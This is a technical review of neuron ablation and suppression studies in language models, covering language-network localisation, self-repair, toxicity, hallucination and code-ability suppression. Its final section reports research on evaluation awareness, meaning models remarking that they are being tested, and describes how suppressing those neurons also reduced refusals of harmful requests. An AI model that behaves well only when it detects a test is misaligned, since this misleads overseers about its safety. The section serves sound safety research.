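Researchers disagree about whether language models contain a "language network" like the one in the human brain, and the dispute involves both the replacement value and the selection method. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for one using a neuroscience technique that Kryvosheieva and colleagues later adapted to grammar. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and recorded activations at the output of every layer. Their units are therefore dimensions of the residual stream, not neurons.

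They ranked the units by t-value and counted the top 1 per cent as the language network. A unit's t-value is the difference between its average activations on sentences and on non-words, divided by the standard error of that difference. In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, the top 1 per cent is about 1,311 of 131,072 units.

Ablating these units destroyed the models' language. After this ablation, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence normally when an equal number of random units were ablated instead. Across ten models, ablating even 0.125 per cent of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while equal random ablations had little effect.

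Hanna and colleagues object that this damage may have nothing to do with language. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just storing those values imprecisely can ruin a model. They argue that a search for large differences in activation tends to find such outliers, and that zeroing them would damage any ability. The outliers presumably include the massive activations that keep attention working.

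The argument relies on earlier studies of outliers, and the way AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units weakens it. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference between its responses to sentences and non-words and the uncertainty of that difference by 20, so the t-value stays the same. An outlier would therefore enter the set only if its responses to sentences and non-words differed consistently, however large its activations were. That is possible, and repeating the ablation without the known outliers would test it.

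A more basic problem is that the experiment measured only language. Martin Schrimpf, one of the team's two supervisors, said in an EPFL news article that the damaged models could probably still do everything else, but that the team had not tested this (Peterse, 2025). Without such a test, the experiment cannot distinguish language units from units that everything depends on.

Hanna and colleagues took a different approach, comparing circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to perform a task even when everything outside it receives activations from an altered input. They measured how well a circuit performs a task by its faithfulness:

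$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the score when the whole model receives the altered input. If these scores are 0.8, 0.575 and −0.7, the faithfulness is 1.275 / 1.5, or 0.85.

In five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on each of ten tasks. Five tasks were formal, meaning they tested the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The other five were functional, such as recalling capital cities and tracking which object is in which box.

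Circuits for different formal tasks shared few connections, though they would be expected to share many if models had a single language network. The median overlap (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either) was 0.15 between two formal tasks, only slightly higher than the 0.11 between a formal and a functional task.

The tasks separated more clearly when the researchers tested each circuit on other tasks. A circuit for one formal task had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on another formal task, while the median between formal and functional tasks was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. Faithfulness and overlap can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits might share only a tenth of their connections, but those could account for most of the circuits' performance. Even so, 0.11 is low and gives little support to the idea that one network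 handles all formal tasks.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect on other abilities, which the original study did not. Han and colleagues accept the objection to zeroing and use activation patching instead. In six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they selected the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on each of 46 tasks. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with those from an altered version of the problem.

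Patching the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 per cent on average on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5 per cent on formal, physical and social reasoning tasks. Patching the neurons for a physical reasoning task had a less selective effect, lowering accuracy by 16.0 per cent on other physical tasks and by 4.1 per cent on other kinds of task.

Patching alone could exaggerate this selectivity. In a pair such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", a neuron that helps the model parse the prompt probably has nearly the same activation on both prompts. Swapping the two values would then do no harm, even if the model needs that neuron for arithmetic. Han and colleagues report similar results with zero and mean ablation, which do remove such contributions, so the selectivity is probably real.

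They also found a sharper contrast in overlap than Hanna and colleagues did. Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, more than four times the 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. The contrast may be sharper partly because many of their tasks are closely related. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a determiner and a noun, and nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic. The two studies also differ in model size and in what they count as a unit.

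The evidence suggests that models have neurons that matter much more for language tasks than for reasoning. It does not show that these neurons form a single network, or that the units AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated were selective for language.

### Units that respond and units that matter

AlKhamissi and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly to the criticism. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which two of them wrote with others, is the closest thing to a reply. It tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images, and casts doubt on the selection method for abilities other than language. A contrast localiser finds units by comparing activations in two conditions, as the test with sentences and non-words does.

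To find units for social reasoning, one study compared ten stories about a person who holds a false belief with ten stories about an outdated photograph. To find units for mathematics, it compared hard and easy arithmetic. It then zeroed the 1 per cent of units that ranked highest, the 1 per cent that ranked lowest, or a random 1 per cent.

Zeroing the highest-ranked units did not consistently do more damage than the controls. On a standard mathematics benchmark, zeroing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage. Zeroing the mathematics units also harmed social reasoning more than zeroing the social units did, on all three tests. These results show that a unit's response to a task is poor evidence that the model needs that unit for the task. They don't refute the language localiser, which uses far more examples and a much starker contrast.

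The ranking method also affects which language an ablation harms. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for Chinese and English neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They zeroed the top-ranked neurons for one language and compared how much the loss rose on each language.

They first ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the activation fell to zero. Zeroing the Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models. Zeroing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, and in Llama-3.1-70B it hurt Chinese more. A researcher might conclude that models have special neurons for Chinese but usually not for English.

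When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages, this asymmetry disappeared. In the nine models they tested this way, the Chinese and English neurons were each selective in seven. A neuron can be very active on English text without affecting predictions much, so the two methods select different neurons. Under the first ranking, when the researchers combined both ablations, the loss rose more on the targeted language than on the other one in all 17 models.

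### Removing a property or changing it

Ablation can also miss neurons that a model uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied M-BERT, an older multilingual model that assigns each word a vector of 768 numbers at every layer. They call these numbers neurons, although the numbers correspond to dimensions of the residual stream. They ranked the neurons by relevance to a grammatical property, such as gender, and compared two interventions on the top-ranked ones.

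One was zero ablation. The other shifted each selected number from its typical value for one gender towards its typical value for the other:

$$h_k' = h_k + \alpha_k \left( q_k^{\text{new}} - q_k^{\text{old}} \right)$$

where $h_k$ is the number's original value, $q_k^{\text{old}}$ and $q_k^{\text{new}}$ are its averages over words of each gender, and $\alpha_k$ sets the size of the shift, up to 8 for the highest-ranked number.

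In an early layer, shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender switched the gender of 37 per cent of the predicted words. Zeroing the same 50 neurons switched none and caused errors in only 1 per cent of predictions. A researcher who used only ablation would have concluded that these neurons have nothing to do with gender.

Zeroing more neurons did not help. In that layer, the researchers could typically zero about 400 of the 768 numbers without affecting the output. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but most were nonsensical punctuation. Between those two points, ablation produced hardly any errors of the intended kind.

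Shifting is a more sensitive test, but it doesn't show whether the model needs those neurons, because a large shift can change a word's gender even if the model could have got it right without them. Shifting also had side effects. In total, 49 per cent of the predictions were wrong, 12 percentage points more than the intended changes account for.

### Self-repair

Antverg and Belinkov's model may have tolerated the ablation because the remaining neurons carried the same information. Later layers can also actively compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues observed in attention layers.

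Suppose a model scores "are" 3.0 higher than "is" after a plural subject, and one neuron directly contributes 2.0 of that difference. If nothing else changed, suppressing the neuron would reduce the difference to 1.0. But if later layers respond by adding 1.4, the difference is 2.4. The researcher then measures a loss of 0.6, less than a third of the neuron's contribution. The model also still scores "are" higher than "is", so a test with minimal pairs shows no damage.

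To detect this, a researcher can record the outputs of all later layers in the intact model, then suppress the neuron while holding those outputs at their recorded values. In the example, the score difference is then 1.0, and comparing this with the ordinary ablation shows the compensation of 1.4. However, holding later layers fixed also preserves whatever the neuron normally contributes through them, so this method measures only the neuron's direct contribution to the output.

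The overall effect of an ablation understates what the neuron contributed, even if Ahmad and colleagues are right that nothing really gets repaired.

Self-repair can bias a search for side effects in either direction. If later layers compensate for lost grammar but not for lost toxicity, the intervention will look more precise than it is, and grammar may fail suddenly when the researcher suppresses more neurons. If they compensate for the toxicity instead, the researcher may need to suppress many more neurons to get the intended effect, which increases the risk of damaging other abilities. The experiments on single layers and attention heads don't show which case is more common for MLP neurons.

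### Controls for a claim of entanglement

Before attributing a side effect to shared neurons, a researcher should rule out the other explanations with several controls.

1. Select the neurons on one set of examples and measure the effects on another. In a representative model, Wu and colleagues found that the apparent selectivity of single neurons for a concept fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 on new examples.
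2. Rank the neurons by a second method. If the side effect appears with only one ranking, it may come from neurons that the other ranking would have left out.
3. Check the set for outliers and critical units, and repeat the ablation without them.
4. Try several replacement values, at least one of them within the neurons' normal range, and compare them at the same reduction in the unwanted behaviour. A gentler intervention usually does less of everything. If zeroing halves toxicity and costs 6 points of grammar, while damping removes a quarter of the toxicity and costs 3 points, the trade-off is no better.
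5. Ablate many random sets of the same size from the same layers, and a set that raises perplexity by the same amount.
6. Run the experiment in reverse, by suppressing neurons chosen for grammar and measuring the unwanted behaviour. Han and colleagues did this for every pair of their 46 tasks, 2,070 combinations in all.
7. If there seems to be no side effect, suppress the neurons in larger groups and check for self-repair before concluding that they have only one function.

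A further experiment would test whether shared neurons cause the side effect. Suppose a researcher finds 200 neurons for toxic text and 200 for agreement, with 30 in both sets. If the shared neurons are the cause, suppressing those 30 alone should reduce both toxicity and accuracy on agreement, while suppressing the other 170 toxicity neurons should leave accuracy on agreement mostly intact. If suppressing the 170 lowers that accuracy just as much, the overlap does not explain the side effect.

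## Experiments that suppress toxic, false or other targeted output

Few experiments that suppress neurons to remove an unwanted behaviour include all of these controls, but several report both how much of the behaviour disappeared and what else the model lost. Suppression roughly halves toxic output in some models, has so far done little to reduce false answers, and can bring a model's scores on programming tests close to zero. The main experiments on toxicity and programming measure side effects partly by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is a poor guide to them.

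### Neurons as detectors of toxic text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, compared several ways of suppressing neurons linked to toxic text in seven base models from 2019 to 2023. To find these neurons, they ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments from Wikipedia and recorded each neuron's highest pre-activation in each comment. They scored each neuron as a toxicity detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random toxic comment gives a higher value than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

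They count every output of the linear layers outside attention as a neuron, which includes both hidden units and the outputs of an MLP block's last weight matrix. Most of the critical units that Qin and colleagues found are of the second kind.

The simplest intervention sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero, and another damps them all by the same factor. A method called AurA gives each neuron with a score above 0.5 its own factor:

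$$\alpha = 1 - 2(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5) = 2(1 - \mathrm{AUROC})$$

AurA halves the output of a neuron that scores 0.75 as a detector, and it would silence a perfect detector. The best detectors in these models scored about 0.85 to 0.9, which means AurA multiplied their output by about 0.3 to 0.2. In practice, then, it never silences a neuron completely.

AurA also slightly damps many neurons that have nothing to do with toxicity. With this number of comments, an unrelated neuron's score varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.014. Half of unrelated neurons will therefore score above 0.5 by chance, typically by about 0.01, and AurA damps those by about 2 per cent.

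AurA and uniform damping scale a neuron's pre-activation, so they don't reduce its output by a constant factor. With GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, halving a pre-activation of 4 roughly halves the activation. But halving a pre-activation of −3 changes the activation from about −0.004 to −0.10, so damping can increase the output of a nearly inactive neuron. Zeroing the pre-activation always gives an activation of zero.

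### Zeroing a few neurons or damping many

To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues had each model generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts, then scored the continuations with a classifier. The table gives the results for MPT-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and, when unmodified, a perplexity of 5.98 on Wikipedia text.

| Intervention | Neurons affected | Reduction in toxicity | Change in perplexity |
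|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | All that score above 0.5 | Not reported | Rises to over 1,000 |
| Zeroing | Best number | 1.1-fold | +0.06 |
| Damping by one factor | All that score above 0.5 | Not reported | Rises to over 1,000 |
| Damping by one factor | Best number | 2.3-fold | +0.92 |
| AurA | All that score above 0.5 | 1.8-fold | +0.34 |

Zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons raised perplexity and also toxicity, which the method is meant to reduce. Halving neurons' activations instead kept perplexity low for up to about 4,000 neurons. Halving the activations of random sets of neurons raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged, so the scores do identify neurons that contribute to toxic text.

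Uniform damping still broke the model when applied to every neuron that detected toxic text better than chance, presumably because many of those neurons are unrelated to toxicity. AurA can include the unrelated neurons because it barely changes them.

The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for all seven models. TriviaQA tests general knowledge with open questions.

| Model | Zeroing: toxicity | Zeroing: perplexity | Zeroing: TriviaQA | AurA: toxicity | AurA: perplexity | AurA: TriviaQA |
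|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.1-fold | −0.17 | +0.3 | 1.3-fold | −0.96 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.1-fold | −0.01 | −0.3 | 2.1-fold | +0.52 | −15.5 |
| Falcon-40B | 1.0-fold | −0.01 | −0.7 | 1.6-fold | +0.24 | −4.8 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1-fold | +0.06 | +0.7 | 1.8-fold | +0.34 | −9.4 |
| MPT-30B | 1.1-fold | +0.06 | −1.6 | 1.6-fold | +0.26 | −5.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.9-fold | +1.94 | −17.2 | 1.7-fold | +1.98 | −2.6 |
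| Mistral-7B | 3.7-fold | +0.54 | −6.5 | 2.2-fold | +0.72 | −2.6 |

For each model, the researchers tried zeroing different numbers of neurons and reported the result that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2 points. Choosing the number after seeing the results gave zeroing an advantage in the comparison with AurA, which had no settings to tune.

Even with this advantage, zeroing barely reduced toxicity in the first five models, which don't have gated neurons. Perplexity stayed far below the limit in those models, so either zeroing more neurons stopped reducing toxicity, or the next number tested pushed perplexity past the limit. AurA reduced toxicity much further, but it raised perplexity more than zeroing did in four of the five models and lowered TriviaQA accuracy more in all five.

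In Mistral-7B and Llama 2, which have gated neurons, zeroing neurons reduced toxicity more than AurA did. In Mistral-7B, it also raised perplexity less. Suau and colleagues found that the best damping factor for Mistral-7B was 0, which is the same as zeroing. They suggest that the difference in architecture may be responsible.

Damping therefore doesn't always do less damage than zeroing. A fair comparison would hold toxicity constant, because in these results the method that removed more toxicity usually also did more damage. AurA's clearest advantage is that it works reasonably well in every model without a search.

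### Knowledge lost behind a small rise in perplexity

In Llama 2, zeroing and AurA raised perplexity by almost the same amount, but zeroing lowered the TriviaQA score by 17.2 points and AurA lowered it by 2.6, so perplexity alone would have made them look about equally harmful.

AurA's worst result on TriviaQA is in Falcon-7B, where accuracy fell from 38.2 to 22.7 per cent while perplexity rose only from 9.00 to 9.52. Suau and colleagues attribute part of this loss to longer answers. The test accepts only an exact match, so "The Orioles come from Baltimore" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Baltimore". When they also accepted answers that contained the intact model's answer, the loss shrank from 15.5 points to about 9. Longer answers are still a side effect, but a much less serious one than lost knowledge.

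A loss of this kind may have little effect on perplexity because few tokens in an article depend on a specific fact. If the whole rise in Falcon-7B's perplexity came from 2 per cent of the tokens, such as names and dates, the probability of the right token in those places would drop to about 6 per cent of its former value.

The average over five question-answering tests also understates the loss. In Falcon-7B it fell by only 2.4 points, partly because the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose by 5.4 points. AurA raised the TruthfulQA score in all seven models. This may be a real gain in truthfulness, but in the experiments by Kong and colleagues, damage that lowered every other score also raised the TruthfulQA score in two of three models.

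AurA also made toxic text much harder for the models to predict, with a median rise in perplexity of 193. This effect is partly intended, but would presumably be a drawback in a model that has to recognise or moderate toxic comments.

In a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions, AurA halved toxicity on average when a prompt asked the model to be toxic. But it failed for some prompts that asked the model to be unethical and foolish, probably because the Wikipedia comments don't capture those traits.

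Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, applied the same factor to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that accept both images and text. They chose neurons by taking toxic replies to images and comparing them with detoxified versions. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 45.0 to 4.5 per cent. This reduction is not directly comparable with AurA's much smaller one on text, because Wang and colleagues counted whole responses that GPT-4 and human reviewers judged harmful, whereas the AurA figure came from a toxicity classifier applied to short continuations. They claim that the method preserves fluency and reasoning about images.

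### Neurons that predict false answers

Language models often give confident false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's contribution to an answer as the length of its output vector divided by the length of the whole block's output vector. They trained a linear classifier on these measurements to separate true from false answers to TriviaQA questions, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

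The classifiers used very few neurons. The one for Llama-3.1-8B used about nine, or 0.02 in every thousand. On TriviaQA, the classifiers were right for 70 to 84 per cent of answers, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers that used random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often a model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text in its prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, or helped with a harmful request. They call these behaviors over-compliance. All four generally became more common as the factor increased, although some models showed temporary drops.

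The effect seems modest. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, zeroing the neurons lowers over-compliance by 2 or 3 points, and tripling their activations raises it by 5 or 6.

A model that responds less to its prompt in general would do better on all four tests, so lower compliance isn't always an improvement. The test with misleading text, for example, measures how often the model follows the information it is given, which users want it to do when they ask for a summary of a document. To show that suppression reduces only excessive compliance, researchers would also have to test ordinary requests.

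### Attempts to reduce false answers by suppression

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi tested directly whether scaling H-neurons changes how often a model gives false answers. They selected neurons separately for six domains, including general knowledge, law, science and code, and tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200 new questions per domain.

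Zeroing the neurons raised the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, or about seven more false answers in 3,600, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations lowered the rate by 0.06 points. Changing random neurons also had almost no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of false answers but cannot be used to change them.

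This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding on over-compliance, which concerns a different outcome. The test is also not very sensitive, because in most of the six domains the model chooses from a few fixed answers, and changes in confidence that don't alter its first choice aren't detected. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that suppressing these neurons makes a model more accurate.

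The neurons also differ between domains. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 on the others, and some did worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers about morality. Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing the wrong neurons could increase false answers in another domain. This didn't happen in their experiment, where zeroing changed the rate in other domains by only 0.01 points.

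In September 2026, a replication by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did find an effect, but it was opposite to the one expected. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, and found nine H-neurons for TriviaQA in Gemma and seven for biomedical questions (BioASQ) in MedGemma. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions, averaged over five runs.

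| Model and test | Intact | H-neurons zeroed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 points in MedGemma, though it should have raised accuracy if the neurons caused false answers. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which would be expected if any disturbance of these neurons did slight general damage.

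Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as statistically significant and beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the zeroed model with the intact one, not with the random control. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so only 1 point of the loss, or about five questions in 500, is specific to the H-neurons. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points in the other direction, twice the effect of zeroing the H-neurons.

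When selecting the neurons, the researchers counted any explicit refusal as an incorrect answer. If they did the same when measuring the effect of suppression, a model that said "I don't know" more often would have scored worse even if it gave fewer false answers. Counting false answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened. The researchers name general damage as another possible explanation, which they did not test.

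The effects may be so small because suppressing the selected neurons leaves many others that carry much the same information. In the researchers' other checks, 19 of the 22 H-neurons found for three sets of questions in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set. The penalty in the classifier tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the rest. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the average overlap between sets was 0.45 to 0.69. Suppressing whole groups might have a larger effect on false answers, but would probably have more side effects too.

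### Removing the ability to write code

Some researchers suppress a useful ability to test whether the neurons they select are specific to it. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (August 2026) suppressed programming ability in Qwen3-4B, an instruction-following model with 9,728 neurons (hidden units) in each of its 36 MLP blocks.

They score each neuron by how much it contributes to its block's output at each token:

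$$e_i = a_i\, v_i \cdot \hat{d}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the write vector and $\hat{d}$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the block's whole output. The scores of all the neurons in a block add up to the length of that output. The researchers had the model write solutions to 378 Python problems, averaged each neuron's score over the resulting 98,560 tokens, and subtracted a margin for uncertainty. This favours neurons that contribute steadily over those that are very active at a few tokens.

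A neuron that contributes steadily to code may contribute just as much to every other kind of text. To avoid such neurons, Wang and colleagues score all the neurons again on Wikipedia articles. They then pick the neurons that rank highest for code, skipping any that also rank near the top for Wikipedia. This step let them zero about 97 neurons per layer, or 1 per cent, whereas zeroing ten or more per layer without it severely damaged the model's writing in general.

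The table gives accuracy after different groups of MLP neurons were set to zero. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, MATH-500 and AMC test mathematics, and MMLU-Redux and GPQA test knowledge. The neurons for code were selected using MBPP+.

| Neurons zeroed | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MATH-500 | AMC | MMLU-Redux | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 82.3 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 81.4 | 45.5 |
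| Code, 1 per cent, with exclusion | 1.2 | 3.2 | 85.4 | 75.1 | 82.4 | 52.5 |
| Code, 1 per cent, with exclusion, ranked by a gradient method | 3.1 | 0.0 | 61.4 | 35.1 | 76.4 | 31.8 |
| Code, 5 per layer, no exclusion | 0.0 | 74.3 | 92.8 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 45.0 |
| Mathematics, 1 per cent, with exclusion | 67.5 | 70.2 | 29.0 | 11.9 | 77.8 | 40.4 |

Zeroing the code neurons almost eliminated correct programs but did not lower scores on the knowledge tests. (The apparent gain on GPQA is 14 questions out of 198 and may be chance.) Mathematics scores fell by 9 and 12 points, and suppressing mathematics neurons lowered programming scores by 12 to 16 points. Programming and mathematics therefore probably share some neurons that matter much less for Wikipedia text. The exclusion step cannot remove those neurons because it only uses Wikipedia text.

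The gradient method also reduced programming scores to almost nothing, with the same number of neurons and the same exclusion step, but it lowered the MATH-500 score by 33 points instead of 9. Most of that damage was therefore avoidable, so it doesn't show that programming and mathematics are inseparable. Another ranking, which favours neurons with steady contributions regardless of size, left both programming scores slightly above normal, so suppressing 1 per cent of the neurons doesn't by itself destroy the ability to program.

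The exclusion step doesn't depend much on the choice of text. Replacing Wikipedia with 10,000 documents from the wider web changed no score by more than about 3 points. Suppressing mathematics neurons in two other models produced the same general pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 50 neurons per layer lowered MATH-500 from 50.4 to 8.8 per cent, GPQA from 29.8 to 24.8, and MMLU-Redux from 72.9 to 69.9.

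### What happens as the dose rises

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of code neurons that they zeroed in Qwen3-4B.

| Share zeroed per layer | Neurons per layer, approximately | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.10 per cent | 10 | 82.9 | 75.9 |
| 0.25 per cent | 24 | 75.6 | 64.3 |
| 0.50 per cent | 49 | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| 0.75 per cent | 73 | 23.2 | 33.9 |
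| 1.00 per cent | 97 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

Accuracy declines at every step, with no single point at which the ability disappears, whereas nearly all the damage in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct came with the last of its four critical units. The steady decline suggests that many neurons each contribute to programming, and that the result is unlikely to come from one critical unit that happened to be in the set.

However, the shape of the curve depends partly on the test. Between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, scores fell by 35 points on HumanEval+ but by only 5 on MBPP+, although both tests ask for short Python programs.

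These scores also exaggerate the underlying loss, because one wrong token can ruin a whole program. If a program has 100 tokens, any error is fatal, and errors are independent, then a drop in token accuracy from 99.8 to 96.6 per cent reduces the share of working programs from 82 to 3 per cent. At the highest dose, the model's perplexity on the MBPP+ problems rose by 77 per cent, which is serious but far from a complete loss of the ability to predict code.

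Wang and colleagues tried to suppress Python comprehensions, which build a list in one line by applying an expression to every item in another list. They used 1,000 statements containing comprehensions to select neurons, then zeroed ten per layer. The number of solutions with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16 on MBPP+ and from 36 to 14 on HumanEval+.

They say that this largely preserved the correctness of the programs, but they measured correctness only for solutions that still contained a comprehension, which excludes every incorrect program without one. In one example, the model should return the square of every number in a list, but it writes only the expression for the square and leaves out the loop. Two other examples have missing brackets, which is close to a grammatical error in code. They chose these examples to show failures, so it's unclear how common such errors are.

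The most useful curve for a safety intervention would show side effects alongside the intended effect at each dose. Wang and colleagues' curve for Qwen3-4B covers only programming, and they report the other abilities only at a dose of 1 per cent. Their results therefore don't show whether a smaller dose would have spared mathematics while still removing most of the ability to program.

They do report two doses for mathematics neurons in OLMo-3.1-32B, the largest model they tested:

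| Share zeroed per layer | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 79.9 | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| 1 per cent | 56.8 | 14.2 | 39.8 | 82.7 |
| 5 per cent | 6.7 | 7.5 | 37.8 | 77.8 |

Most of the loss on GPQA occurred by 1 per cent, while most of the loss on MMLU-Redux came between 1 and 5 per cent, so different side effects can appear at different doses. Some of GPQA's expert-level science questions need calculation, so part of the early loss may come from weaker mathematics.

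### Where perplexity and ability disagree

Suppressing the largest number of code neurons raised Qwen3-4B's perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 2.8 per cent, even though the model lost nearly all its programming score and about a tenth of its score on MATH-500. The rise was small partly because the researchers had spared the neurons that matter most for Wikipedia text, then measured perplexity on text from the same source. Perplexity on the mathematics problems rose by 24 per cent, which gives a better idea of the damage.

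Perplexity can also greatly overstate the damage an intervention does. When Wang and colleagues zeroed five code neurons per layer without the exclusion step, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 741 per cent, but the MATH-500 score fell by less than 2 points and scores on the two knowledge tests hardly changed. Perhaps the suppressed neurons matter mainly for continuing plain text, which the model rarely has to do in these tests because it answers questions in its own words.

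The same intervention reduced the model's HumanEval+ score to zero, but the model solved 74 per cent of the MBPP+ problems, so it can clearly still program. It probably fails at something specific to HumanEval+, such as how the problems are presented or the required answer format. Reading the failed programs would show the cause, and whether the neurons have anything to do with programming.

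## When the side effect is a change in refusal

Suppressing neurons can change how often a model refuses harmful requests without damaging its language or benchmark scores. In the clearest example, neurons were suppressed to stop models from writing that they were being tested. These statements almost disappeared and general accuracy held steady, but one model also refused fewer harmful requests. About half of that drop seems to have come from suppressing neurons that directly promote refusal, whether or not the model treats the request as a test.

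### Neurons behind remarks about being tested

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In safety tests, the chain of thought sometimes includes a remark that the user may be testing the model. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It worries them because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer in testing than it is in use. An obvious remedy is to suppress the awareness and rerun the test.

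Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the neurons responsible for a model saying that it is being tested, in QwQ-32B and three successive training checkpoints of OLMo 3. Each model has 32 billion parameters and about 1.77 million neurons. The researchers compared each neuron's activation in sentences that mention a test with its activation in the rest of the same chains of thought, and ranked the neurons by the size of the difference relative to its spread. They then fixed each top-ranked neuron at its average activation outside those sentences, a form of mean replacement.

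Before the intervention, between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent of responses contained such a remark, depending on the model and test. Fixing 5,000 neurons, or 0.3 per cent of the total, cut that share to at most 1.4 per cent, while fixing random neurons in the same layers had little effect. QwQ-32B scored 66.0, 84.0 and 86.7 per cent on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following before the intervention, and 66.8, 84.0 and 88.1 per cent after it. Even fixing 30,000 neurons changed none of these scores by more than 1.3 points. The researchers used only 100 questions from each test and ran them twice, so they could have missed a loss of two or three points.

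On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that can use tools such as web search, QwQ-32B's refusal rate fell from 31.0 per cent to 22.3 per cent when 10,000 neurons were held fixed.

Some of the selected neurons promote words that fit how they were selected, such as one in layer 50 that promotes "test", "testing" and "tests". Another selected neuron, in layer 44, promotes "refuse" and "avoid", although only 3 of the 147 sentences used to find QwQ-32B's neurons explicitly mention refusing.

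### Three routes from the neurons to refusal

Feng and colleagues consider three ways that fixing these neurons could lower refusal. The model's final answer depends on its chain of thought, so removing a remark about a test could make the answer more compliant. The model might also recognise tests without saying so, and the intervention could weaken that recognition. Or the neurons might write directly to the refusal direction, the direction in the residual stream along which activations differ between refusing and complying. In that case, the intervention would weaken refusal even in a model with no concept of being tested.

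To check whether missing text was enough to explain the drop, the researchers used SorryBench, a set of 440 potentially unsafe requests. They ran each request three times and kept the 1,208 cases in which QwQ-32B did not mention a test, either when intact or with its neurons fixed, so there was no such text to remove. The table shows how the refusal rate changed from 56.5 per cent in the intact model.

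| Neurons fixed | Selected neurons (points) | Random neurons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 5,000 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| 10,000 | −5.5 | −1.4 |
| 20,000 | −9.3 | +0.4 |
| 30,000 | −10.1 | −2.0 |

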